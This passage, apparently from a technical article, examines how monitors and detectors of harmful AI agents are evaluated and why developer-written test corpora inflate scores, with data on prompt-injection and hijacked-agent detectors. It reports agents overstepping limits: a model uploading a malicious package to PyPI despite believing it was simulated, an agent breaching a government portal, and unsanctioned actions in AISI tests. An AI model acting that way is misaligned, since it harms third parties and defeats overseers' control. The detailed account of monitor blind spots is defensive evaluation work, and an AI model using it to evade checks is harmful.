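A separate experiment tested a detector that equates harm with leaving the declared scope. After the developer declared which tools each agent could use, false positives on benign sessions fell from 41.7% to zero, but the share of harmful sessions the detector missed rose from 25.9% to 100%. In all 54 harmful sessions, the agent had done the damage with permitted tools. If the developer had built a corpus in which every harmful agent used a forbidden tool, the same detector could have scored perfectly.

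The developer based another detector directly on the Hugging Face report, in which agents had written files and later read commands back from them. He wrote a rule to flag any computing step that used a file the session had just created, which seemed a clear sign of an attack. The rule stopped every benign data-processing agent he tried, because ordinary data-processing jobs clean a dataset, save it and read it back to check it. A corpus built only from incident reports wouldn't contain such jobs, since people don't file incident reports when a job succeeds.

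### Tests that pass on a mechanism that cannot work

The developer also had 24 unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, for a mechanism that could never have fired. It was meant to catch an agent that spreads a harmful plan over several sessions, keeping its risk score just below the alarm level in each. The mechanism carried part of the score over to the next session:

1. The software limited the score that one session could pass on to 0.20.
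2. It multiplied that score by 0.5 before adding it to the next session, so a session could inherit at most 0.10.
3. An attacker staying just under the alarm level would have had to inherit 0.12 to set off the alarm.

All 24 tests passed. They correctly checked that the software did this arithmetic properly, but none checked whether the total could ever reach the alarm level. The developer discovered the fault only when he wrote an attack designed to beat the mechanism and found that the attack was unnecessary because the total could never reach that level.

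After he corrected the limit, the mechanism held an attacker to 3.103 attempts per hour, close to the 3.106 he had calculated. But it also multiplied false positives on benign sessions by 2.16 to 5.42, and he concluded that he couldn't deploy it. He had forgotten to ask whether the alarm could go off, and he had also decided what to test. Unit tests are a narrower tool than a corpus of traces, but the same gap can arise in both.

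### Results on matched pairs

The most informative test in the post uses an external corpus, from which the developer selected harmful sessions and matching benign ones. His monitor blocked 50.0% of the harmful sessions and 48.8% of the benign ones. One rule, meant to detect an agent gaining extra privileges, fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 benign ones because it was detecting ordinary administrative work, which harmful agents also do.

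He demoted that rule and two similar ones. The false-positive rate fell to 4.7%, but recall fell to 9.1%. The gap between the two rates grew from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points, which he didn't consider a real improvement because the monitor had never been good at telling the sessions apart.

In AISI's incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that prevalence, 8.4% of alerts from the original rules would be correct, so an alert would give the operator almost no information. With the demoted rules, about 15% would be correct, but the monitor would miss ten of every eleven harmful sessions. AISI ran its tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so harmful sessions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, which would make both percentages lower.

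These results are limited too, because the developer chose the pairs himself and, as he admits, his paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for this measurement. He used the set he could reproduce from his code. Still, conditions favored his monitor on the traces he wrote, and its weakness became obvious once someone else's harmful sessions were paired with similar benign ones.

### A detector frozen before its test

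The developer also tried to set up a test that he couldn't influence. It concerns an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model had been told it had no internet access and repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. The developer wrote a detector for a sequence of reasoning in which an agent recognises that its surroundings may be real, states a rule against what it is about to do, and then does it anyway. As he points out, the detector's success on the material he used to build it proves nothing.

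On 1 August, before the transcript of the incident was public, he registered the test. He published the detector with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change to the file. He also published the threshold, the scoring rule and four predictions, and named the ones he expected to fail. He promised to publish the result whatever it was, and not to patch the detector and rerun it. A day later he added the method for dividing a transcript into steps, because he realised it would determine the denominator for one of the predictions.

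On 5 August he registered the same detector for a second test on transcripts that he says AISI has committed to publishing. He marked this registration as contaminated because he had already read AISI's report, which describes the kind of reasoning his detector looks for.

The material for the first test now exists. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript with its analysis of the incidents, which Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, dates to 9 September. AISI published a follow-up on its own incident on 23 October. The developer does not appear to have published results for either registration.

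A good result on the first test would be some evidence that the detector works, because freezing the detector prevents tuning on the transcript. But the developer wrote the detector after reading Anthropic's account of this same incident, so only the transcript's details would be new to him. The transcript is also only one independent case, so a success would show that the detector can catch one such incident but would give no false-positive rate for ordinary sessions. The case may also be hard to detect. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

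### Authorship effects in medicine and psychiatry

Researchers in other fields have measured how much better a tool looks when its designers test it. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) collected tests of nine questionnaires and scoring systems that psychiatric hospitals and prisons use to judge who is likely to become violent. The tests covered 30,165 people in 104 samples. The paper compared studies that had one of the tool's designers as an author with studies that did not. It left out calibration studies because those were likely to give inflated results, so scoring tools on the data used to build them shouldn't account for the difference it found.

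They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A useless tool scores 1. The first version of the engineers' monitor scores (70/30)/(12/88), or about 17. The ratio was 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) in the designers' studies and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in the independent ones. At a false-positive rate of 12%, these ratios correspond to recalls of 46% and 30%.

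The evidence is weaker than these intervals suggest. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies. When Singh and colleagues allowed for the type of offence and for the age and ethnic mix of the people assessed, the difference became borderline (*p* = 0.08). The main analysis grouped moderate-risk people with high-risk people. When the researchers grouped them with low-risk people instead, they found no clear effect. One earlier review found an authorship effect, but another, by co-designers of two of the tools, found similar accuracy in both groups of studies.

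If the effect is real, it need not involve dishonesty. Singh and colleagues suggest that designers may train staff better and follow the manual more closely, leave poor results unpublished, or test people who resemble those they developed the tool for. A monitor's engineers could do all of these things. They know which logs it needs and which sessions it was meant for, so it may really work better in their hands, but a customer can't count on the same performance.

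A designer or translator of the tool was an author of 25 of the 83 studies, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

The choice of cases can also raise a score, whoever runs the test. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared published evaluations of medical tests with different study designs. The largest overestimates came from studies that compared patients already known to have a disease with a separate group of healthy people. In practice, doctors use a test on patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain, including some in the early stages of the disease and others who have a different illness with similar symptoms.

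A corpus of 100 blatant attacks and 100 plainly innocent tasks has the same design. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of blatant attacks and 40% of subtle ones, and flags 1% of plainly innocent sessions and 20% of innocent sessions that look suspicious. If real traffic contains equal numbers of the easy and hard cases within each group, the results are:

| Cases | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
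| Easy cases only | 90% | 1% |
| Easy and hard cases in equal numbers | 65% | 10.5% |

Lijmer and colleagues also found inflated accuracy where researchers had confirmed positive results with one method and negative results with another. Monitor developers do something similar when they read every flagged session closely but only glance at the others before accepting them as harmless.

A model can perform much worse for a customer than its developer reported. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that warned staff when a patient was at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on patient records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The model was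 much less able to separate patients with sepsis from the others than Epic had reported. It missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, yet still burdened staff with many alerts.

This result comes from one hospital and the version in use at the time. It doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the patients and the researchers' way of deciding who had sepsis and when were also different. But a hospital buying the model faced all of these differences at once, and it could learn little about their combined effect from the developer's figures.

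### What a second author adds

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the test cases, which helps to the extent that this person overlooks different things from the detector's authors. An experiment in software engineering suggests that people working separately overlook the same things more often than one would hope.

Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail on the same input, and the vote will nearly always be right. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote programs from a single specification, and the researchers ran all the programs on the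 same large set of inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Authors who never communicate can still make the same errors, because some parts of a problem are harder than others for nearly everyone. This also applies to thinking up harmful traces. Suppose each author overlooks 40% of the kinds of harm that matter. If they overlook them independently, two authors will both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Now suppose that half the kinds are fairly obvious, so that each author overlooks 10% of them, and half are obscure, so that each overlooks 70%. Each author still overlooks 40% overall, but both miss (0.1² + 0.7²)/2, or 25%. A third author like them lowers this to 17%, compared with 6% if all three were independent.

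A second author is well worth having, but two people who learned about agent failures from the same few incident reports will share many blind spots. Someone with different blind spots would help more. If the kinds of harm that are obscure to the first author are obvious to the second, and vice versa, each still overlooks 40%, but together they miss only 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%.

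## What the authors' own corpus can establish

A team with a new monitor may have only the traces it wrote itself for testing. Those traces can't show how often the monitor will catch new harm, but they can settle several narrower questions, some of them at least as well as an outside test would.

### Known failures stay fixed

If a monitor used to catch a trace and now misses it, the latest change probably broke something. The traces don't need to be representative for this use, because the claim is only about those traces. The corpus can also be small. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start for testing an agent, because early changes tend to have large effects. The corpus should also include benign traces.

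A prompted monitor can give different verdicts on the same trace, so one run isn't enough to show that it catches that trace reliably. A monitor that catches a trace on 90% of runs will probably catch it on a single run, but will catch it five times in a row only 59% of the time. The same variation causes false alarms about regressions. If a monitor catches each of 100 harmful traces on 99% of runs, it will catch all 100 in one pass through the set only 37% of the time. The engineers should therefore re-run a missed trace several times before they blame their last change.

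### The mechanism matches its specification

Developers can also check that a detector does what they designed it to do. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) presents a benchmark that plants misleading messages and failed operations in an agent's simulated world. A program reads the databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages, and flags seven kinds of failure. To check this program, Lia and Dipta replaced the agent with a script, so they could set the correct answer for each run in advance. The program classified all 21 scripted runs correctly. It grades finished runs and is not a monitor, but monitor developers can use the same method.

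The advantage of scripting the test cases is that the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. If the script makes a payment twice, the database contains two payments. A scripted attack also runs the whole mechanism from the first action to the alarm, so it would have revealed that the containment software's alarm could never fire.

Scripted runs can't show that the specification is wrong. Lia and Dipta, who call their automatic checks "mechanical", also had two language models judge 200 runs without seeing the program's verdicts. The models agreed with the program on 96.8% and 95.0% of 379 verdicts, and both disagreed with it on eight. Six of those eight involved an action, such as adding a product to a shopping cart, that the models counted as harmful but the program's rules treat as reversible. More scripted runs would not have revealed this disagreement, because the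 authors' rules also determine the right answer for each script.

### What one catch or one miss shows

A single caught trace can show that a monitor detects at least one case of a given kind. If a customer doubts that the engineers' monitor can recognise an encoded password, one example is enough to show that it can, provided the password triggered the alert. The engineers can check this with a matched benign trace in which the agent posts an encoded logo to the same host. If the monitor flags that too, it may be reacting to the encoding or the host.

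*HateCheck* (2020), a suite of tests for hate speech detectors, similarly warns that good performance on one of its tests shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness. Its authors offer the suite as a complement to testing on held-out, real-world data.

Failures are more informative than passes because the authors chose the cases, knew the answers and could patch the monitor. Suppose a good monitor has a 99% chance of passing its authors' corpus and a poor one, after patching, has a 95% chance. Someone who starts with even odds that a monitor is good should raise that probability to 51% after a pass and lower it to 17% after a failure.

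A low score on the authors' own corpus is weaker evidence that a detector will perform poorly elsewhere if they filled the corpus with the hardest attacks they could devise. A detector might catch only 30% of those attacks but most ordinary ones. Each miss is still a weakness, and a developer who publishes it gives customers useful information.

### When the list of cases is complete

Tuning a detector on its test corpus and having the same people write both make its score higher than it would be on cases outside the corpus. If the corpus contains every case that the efficacy claim covers, the detector's score on the corpus is its score for all of them.

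Lia and Dipta's benchmark uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps that an agent operates through 457 kinds of call. Suppose engineers write a rule that decides from a call's name alone whether the agent needs the user's approval, and they check it on all 457. If the rule is right on 450, its accuracy is 98.5%, with no sampling error. If they then fix the rule for the other seven, both its measured and true accuracy rise to 100%.

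The exception is narrow. The seven calls the detector got wrong are 1.5% of the list, but they could be a third of the calls agents make, so only a perfect score would hold for any mix of calls in real traffic. The engineers also decided which calls need approval, and a customer may disagree. The list becomes incomplete as soon as an app adds a new call.

Most importantly, the right verdict must depend only on what the list contains. In one of Lia and Dipta's runs, an agent sent a coworker $200 and received an error message, although the payment had gone through. The agent sent it again, so the coworker received $400 in total. The two calls were alike but only the second did harm, so no table of calls could separate them. A monitor that reads whole traces can receive an unlimited number of different inputs, so the exception may cover one of its rules but not the whole monitor.

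### The first-run log

Teams that follow Anthropic's advice to keep a test for every production incident can also estimate performance on new cases. They need only score each incident before they patch the monitor, and keep the results in a first-run log:

1. Save every released version of the monitor, with its threshold.
2. When an incident comes to light, prepare and label its trace before running any version on it.
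3. Run the version that was in use before anyone knew of the incident, and record the verdict.
4. Patch the monitor, and add the trace to the regression corpus.

Suppose engineers record 40 incidents in a year, and the monitor catches 27 of them on the first run. That is 68%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 80%. The engineers then patch the monitor to catch the 13 it missed, so it now catches all 40 incidents in the regression corpus. Applying the same interval formula to the patched result would give 91% to 100%, which doesn't overlap with the first-run interval.

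Incidents from one attack campaign should count as one independent unit. The 68% is also an average over every version used that year. If the monitor caught 12 of the first 20 incidents and 15 of the last 20, it may have improved by 15 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval for the change runs from −14 to +44. The log also gives no false-positive rate, which the engineers could estimate by scoring a random sample of ordinary sessions each month before writing any exemptions.

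Antivirus testers have used a similar procedure. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) ran 12 products, as they stood on 3 March 2015, on 1,463 pieces of malware that first appeared shortly afterwards. Protection rates ranged from 47% to 99%. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015) used malware that had been circulating in the preceding weeks and months. It ranked 11 of the same products, which detected between 98.6% and 99.9% of that malware. Novelty may not explain the whole gap, because the products could consult their makers' online databases only in the File Detection Test. But the results on familiar malware gave little indication of how widely the products would differ on new malware.

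### Incidents nobody noticed

A first-run log contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI spotted the activity in August, while looking for misaligned behaviour by its models. The government learned of it on 10 September, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. A first-run log kept by either organisation in July would have omitted this incident.

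Such gaps can raise the score substantially. Suppose the log includes every incident that the engineers' monitor catches, but people notice only a third of those it misses. The 13 recorded misses then represent 39 actual misses, and true recall is 27 out of 66, or 41%. This is below the 95% interval, which allows for chance but not for missing incidents.

The engineers can reduce this bias by counting only incidents that were discovered independently of the monitor, for example through a customer's complaint. OpenAI has made such a comparison and claims, according to IT Brief UK, that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others. This is better evidence than a list of the monitor's own catches. But the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, and employees probably noticed the more obvious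 misbehaviour, which should also be easier for a monitor to catch.

### The authors know the threat best

A developer's knowledge is a good reason to involve them in designing test cases. The developer has studied the incidents and knows the agent's tools, while an outsider may invent attacks that could never happen. But the same knowledge went into the monitor, so it doesn't remove the bias from the developer's score.

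Two equally expert developers could also publish very different numbers because they made different choices, such as where to plant instructions. When Lia and Dipta planted instructions in emails, agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they had otherwise passed, compared with 24.3% when the instructions were in text messages. The tasks in the two groups differed too, and Lia and Dipta acknowledge that their figures describe their own placements.

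A monitor's developers could also share what they know with outside authors and leave them to write the test cases. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a similar process for *HateCheck*, whose tests draw on earlier research and on interviews with 21 workers at non-governmental organisations.

### No outsider has the data

This is often a real obstacle, because agent traces can contain customers' code and passwords. It explains why a developer has no independent result, but the monitor's recall on new cases is still unknown.

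Some checks are still possible despite the obstacle. Keeping a first-run log requires no outsider. A colleague who doesn't work on the monitor can hold back some traces, though the evidence is stronger if someone outside the company holds them. Customers can run the monitor on their own sessions and publish only the counts.

### Comparisons between versions remain fair

The most persuasive defence is that a biased corpus can still rank versions of the detector correctly. If the traces are too easy, they are too easy for every version, so the better one should still score higher. The ImageNet results support this for image classifiers, whose ranking stayed largely the same when the test set changed.

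Comparing two detectors on the corpus doesn't reliably show which is better if the authors tuned only one of them on it. Suppose the engineers' patched monitor catches 100% of the harmful traces in the corpus and 76% of new harmful sessions. A colleague who has never seen the corpus builds another monitor, which catches 85% of each. The patched monitor leads by 15 points on the corpus but trails by nine in real use. If the two monitors have equal false alarm rates, engineers who rely on the corpus will reject the better one.

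The measured gap between two monitors on a corpus is the true gap plus any difference in how much the corpus inflates their scores. The inflation is rarely equal for successive versions of one monitor, because the later version contains patches for traces that the earlier one missed.

*Learning from the Worst* reports that its final detector correctly classified 95% of the hateful entries in the *HateCheck* test suite and 93% of the others, and did better than all four models tested in the *HateCheck* paper. But the detector's developers warn that the suite may not be truly independent, because they had collected training examples that exploited weaknesses similar to those the suite tests for.

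The antivirus results show how much a ranking can change on new cases. On circulating malware, ESET had the lowest detection rate of the 11 products at 98.6%, just below ThreatTrack's 98.9% and Lavasoft's 99.7%. On new malware, ESET stopped 86%, Lavasoft 53% and ThreatTrack 47%. This reversal isn't a clean measure of over-fitting either, because losing the online databases may have hurt some products more than others. Still, a customer who chose by the first ranking would have been badly misled about how well the products protect an offline computer against new malware.

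For a fair comparison, the engineers can freeze both monitors and run them on later incidents. Suppose the old one catches 27 of the next 40 and the new one catches 31. They disagree on ten incidents, of which the new monitor catches seven and the old one three. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the engineers still don't know which is better. Both monitors should also raise alerts throughout the period. If only the old one does, its catches will enter the log automatically, while incidents that only the new one would catch will be logged only if somebody notices them.

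### Wording that fits the evidence

A true claim can still mislead readers who assume more testing than took place. *SoK* (2026) examines this problem in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In some of its evaluations, the vendor writes the test plan and the evaluators measure coverage against the vendor's own specification. Coverage can also be uneven. Evaluators can easily test how a device accepts an encrypted connection, because their own machine starts it and has the tools they need. Testing how the device starts a connection is harder, and they have sometimes had to copy their tools onto the device. For a monitor, a complete trace is the easy case to test, and a session with half the log missing might be a harder one.

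The sentences below therefore state what the developers tested. The figures are illustrative, and the last two rows show what evidence from outside the developers' corpus would add.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it licenses |
|---|---|
| Patched regression corpus | This version catches all 40 incidents in our corpus, on each of five runs. |
| Scripted runs with known outcomes | In 21 scripted runs, the monitor flagged everything its specification required and nothing else. |
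| One harmful trace caught and its benign match passed | The monitor can catch an agent that encodes a password before posting it. |
| A miss on the authors' own trace | The monitor can miss a password pasted into one of the company's public pages. |
| Complete list of possible cases | The rule gives the verdict we specified for all 457 calls in this version of the apps. |
| Authors' own traces, set aside before tuning and scored once | The monitor caught 15 of 20 unseen harmful traces that we wrote ourselves, and flagged 2 of 20 benign ones. |
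| First-run log | Of 40 incidents that came to light this year, the version then in use caught 27 (68%, 95% interval 52% to 80%). We don't know how many went unnoticed. |
| Two frozen monitors run on later incidents | The new monitor caught 31 of 40 and the old one 27, which is too small a difference to show which is better. |
| Sequestered set that others wrote | On another group's credential-leak traces, the monitor caught 80% at a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign traces. |
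| Labelled random sample of live sessions | On this customer's coding sessions in September, we estimate that the monitor caught 60% of credential leaks and flagged 1% of benign sessions, with the intervals stated. |

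## How agent detectors perform on other people's data

The two engineers could learn more about their monitor by running it on traces someone else wrote. In October 2026, researchers published two large tests of this kind. Both concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email or a product review, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. Several detectors that did very well on one benchmark were close to useless on another, although some results carried over.

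### Labelling tool outputs by replay

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors that screen each tool output before the agent reads it. Developers usually report how such detectors score on collections of prompts, but inside an agent the detectors have to screen calendar records, lists of transactions and messages such as "Password updated." To test them on such outputs, Liu needed examples with reliable labels.

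AgentDojo, the benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions, supplies the tool calls that complete each of its tasks. Liu used them as follows:

1. Run the correct tool calls in a clean copy of the simulated environment, without a language model, and record each output. Nobody has planted anything there, so every output is benign.
2. Put an attack into every place in the environment that the benchmark sets aside for one.
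3. Run the same calls again.
4. Compare the two runs call by call. An output that has changed gets the label "injected", and one that has stayed the same gets the label "benign".

Liu had first tried labelling each output by searching it for the text of the attack. AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, so this method labelled every output containing a multi-line attack as benign. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

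The replay produced 585 benign and 432 injected outputs. Liu repeated it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added 62 from the InjecAgent collection to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 1,533 benign and 584 injected outputs. The third test set was BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Different groups wrote AgentDojo, InjecAgent and BIPIA.

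For each detector and benchmark, Liu found the threshold that flagged 1% of the benign cases and measured the share of injected cases the detector caught at that threshold. Liu chose the thresholds on the same cases used for scoring, which slightly favours all the detectors.

### Detection rates on three benchmarks

The table shows results for seven of the fifteen detectors. The last two columns give false-positive rates at each detector's default threshold, on outputs from environments with no attacks.

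| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
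| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ was 0.01. Of the 105 possible pairs of detectors, 53 were in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 were in opposite orders, so using BIPIA to choose between two of these detectors for an agent like AgentDojo's is about as reliable as choosing at random.

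The two agent benchmarks had an agreement score of 0.28, which means they rank 67 of the 105 pairs of detectors in the same order. With only fifteen detectors, Liu can't distinguish that from chance, but a moderate real agreement would also be hard to detect.

People choose detectors this way. Liu cites Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of nine guardrails, which concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. The test looked independent because Mozilla.ai had not built PIGuard and PIGuard's developers had not written BIPIA.

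At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the injected outputs in AgentDojo but also flags 20.0% of the benign ones. Its 2.1% detection rate comes from a threshold set to pass 99% of the benign outputs. PIGuard gives many benign outputs very high scores, so this threshold has to be so high that nearly all the attacks pass too.

The 432 injected AgentDojo outputs also use only three attack templates, so Liu's confidence intervals, which treat the outputs as independent, are probably too narrow. Five other templates gave similar results, with Horizon-Labs at 87.9% and PIGuard at 7.9%, although two of the five are variants of one of the original three.

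### False alarms carried over better

The ranking by false-positive rate did carry over between the two agent benchmarks. Kendall's τ was 0.67, which means the two rankings agreed on about five in six pairs of detectors. A team can therefore learn from one set of tool outputs which detectors are likely to raise too many false alarms on another. The rates themselves are less stable. For example, Prismor flagged 6.5% of the benign outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench.

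The detectors' false positive rates on ordinary writing were poor predictors of their rates on AgentDojo. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign outputs. If the system stops a task whenever the detector flags one of the task's outputs, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present, and PIGuard would stop 59.8%. PIGuard gives the message "Password updated." the highest possible suspicion score.

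The tester's settings also affect the results. Sheltron accepts a label for the kind of text it is scanning. When Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs "other" instead of "tool result", Sheltron's false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to 85.6%.

Testing on other people's data can also confirm that a detector works. Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms on either. Wolf Defender came second on AgentDojo and third on τ-bench, but its AgentDojo score may not be independent, because its developers report testing it on data built from AgentDojo's attacks and haven't published its training data. All the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower its detection rate.

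### What the detectors had trained on

Liu next checked whether training data could explain the results. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks). BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, along with 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, but none of the attacks from the test half.

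PIGuard catches 95.1% of the attacks in the test half and 97.9% across both halves. Excluding the attacks it had already seen lowers its detection rate by only 2.8 points because the remaining attacks come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document.

τ-bench allowed the opposite comparison. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying one of the nine it had never seen. With only nine unseen attacks, the comparison could miss a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

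Horizon-Labs' developers publish the script that assembles their training data from public datasets. Liu searched the five sources that contain attacks in documents or tool responses and found no attack from any of the three test sets. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether they include the same attack strings. PIGuard was trained on documents like BIPIA's and Horizon-Labs on structured tool outputs, and each does best on the kind of input it was trained on.

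The evidence for this is fairly thin. Liu could audit the training data of only these two detectors, and the audit finds exact copies but not paraphrases. Some of the other detectors don't fit the pattern neatly. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, although its developers say they trained it on agent inputs, while Prismor caught 72.2% despite being fine-tuned on prompts. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble direct prompts because they openly address the model. This is plausible, but Liu proposed it after seeing the result.

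BIPIA also defines an attack more broadly than AgentDojo does. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, whereas some of BIPIA's only ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these harmless requests, the next best detector caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, removed such cases from BIPIA before using it, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to let through a request to recommend a book, for example.

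Results from two general-purpose language models help separate these explanations. Liu gave each model the user's request and a tool output and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. Llama 3.1, which finished training before AgentDojo existed and so can't have memorised it, caught 55.3% of the attacks on AgentDojo but 8.3% on BIPIA. Qwen 2.5 caught 57.4% on AgentDojo and 14.9% on BIPIA. Neither model had been specially trained as a detector, so part of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from differences in how they define an attack.

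### Detectors trained on one benchmark and tested on another

The second study covers detectors that check the trace of a finished session to detect whether an attacker hijacked the agent. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) began by auditing eleven published evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. Eight evaluations included some change between training and testing, such as new tasks. But six of the eleven had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches and say they may have missed others.

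They then trained five detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 traces written by a language model, and tested them on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo data came from recorded runs of five models and included 2,294 sessions in which an attack succeeded and 392 with no attack. As a control, they also trained the same five types of detector on part of AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of training. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement.

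| What the detector reads | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length and variety of tools | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and which tools the agent used | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| A numerical summary of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
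| Words and word pairs in the whole trace | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every result in the middle column is indistinguishable from chance. The last column shows that detectors can tell AgentDojo's sessions apart, at least when they have trained on similar ones. The first detector's failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because behaviour alone was a fairly weak signal on AgentDojo even with local training.

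The choice of benign cases also affects the result. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 sessions in which an attack had failed and counted them as negatives, the values in the middle column rose to between 0.57 and 0.65. AgentDrift's detectors scored failed attacks lower than ordinary sessions. This improved their results on the larger set, although they were no better at separating successful attacks from ordinary sessions.

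### How templates gave the answer away

The word-based detector scored best on each benchmark when trained on it, but a nearly perfect score can be very weak evidence of efficacy. AgentDrift generated each category of trace from its own template, so the categories differ in wording. The token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training traces and 85% of the failed attacks, but in under 5% of the successful attacks. A classifier can therefore treat the absence of "2026" as a sign of a successful attack.

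Removing that clue doesn't solve the problem, because many other words from the templates carry the same information. When the researchers deleted all digits or replaced the invented names, the AUROC on AgentDrift changed by at most 0.001.

AgentDojo has a simpler clue, five fixed attack strings that appear in 99.6% of the sessions in which the attack succeeded and in none of the benign ones. A rule that searches for those strings reaches an AUROC of 0.998 without any training. The same strings appear in 94.7% of the sessions in which the attack failed, so the rule mostly detects attempted attacks and does little to show whether the agent obeyed. Neither set of clues helps on the other benchmark. At the threshold chosen on AgentDrift, the word-based detector flagged none of the AgentDojo sessions.

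### Holding out tasks, tools or attack goals

Developers who have only one benchmark often split it so that no task appears in both the training and the test cases. An ordinary random split puts sessions of the same task on both sides and treats them as independent, which they are not. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared the two kinds of split using classifiers trained on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks and about 4,400 sessions. Classifiers given the tool names, the length of each response and a code computed from each call's arguments had an AUROC of 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 when the test tasks were new. Classifiers given the text of the calls and responses had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.891. Zavrak attributes the gap to classifiers memorising which tools belong to which task.

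On AgentDrift, holding out tasks barely changed the detectors' scores. The detector that uses behaviour and tools scored 0.023 higher on new tasks, and the one that uses the order of calls scored 0.020 lower. Both differences could be due to chance. Holding out the fictional people and companies made no clear difference either. This is probably because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so even new tasks use only tools that were in the training data.

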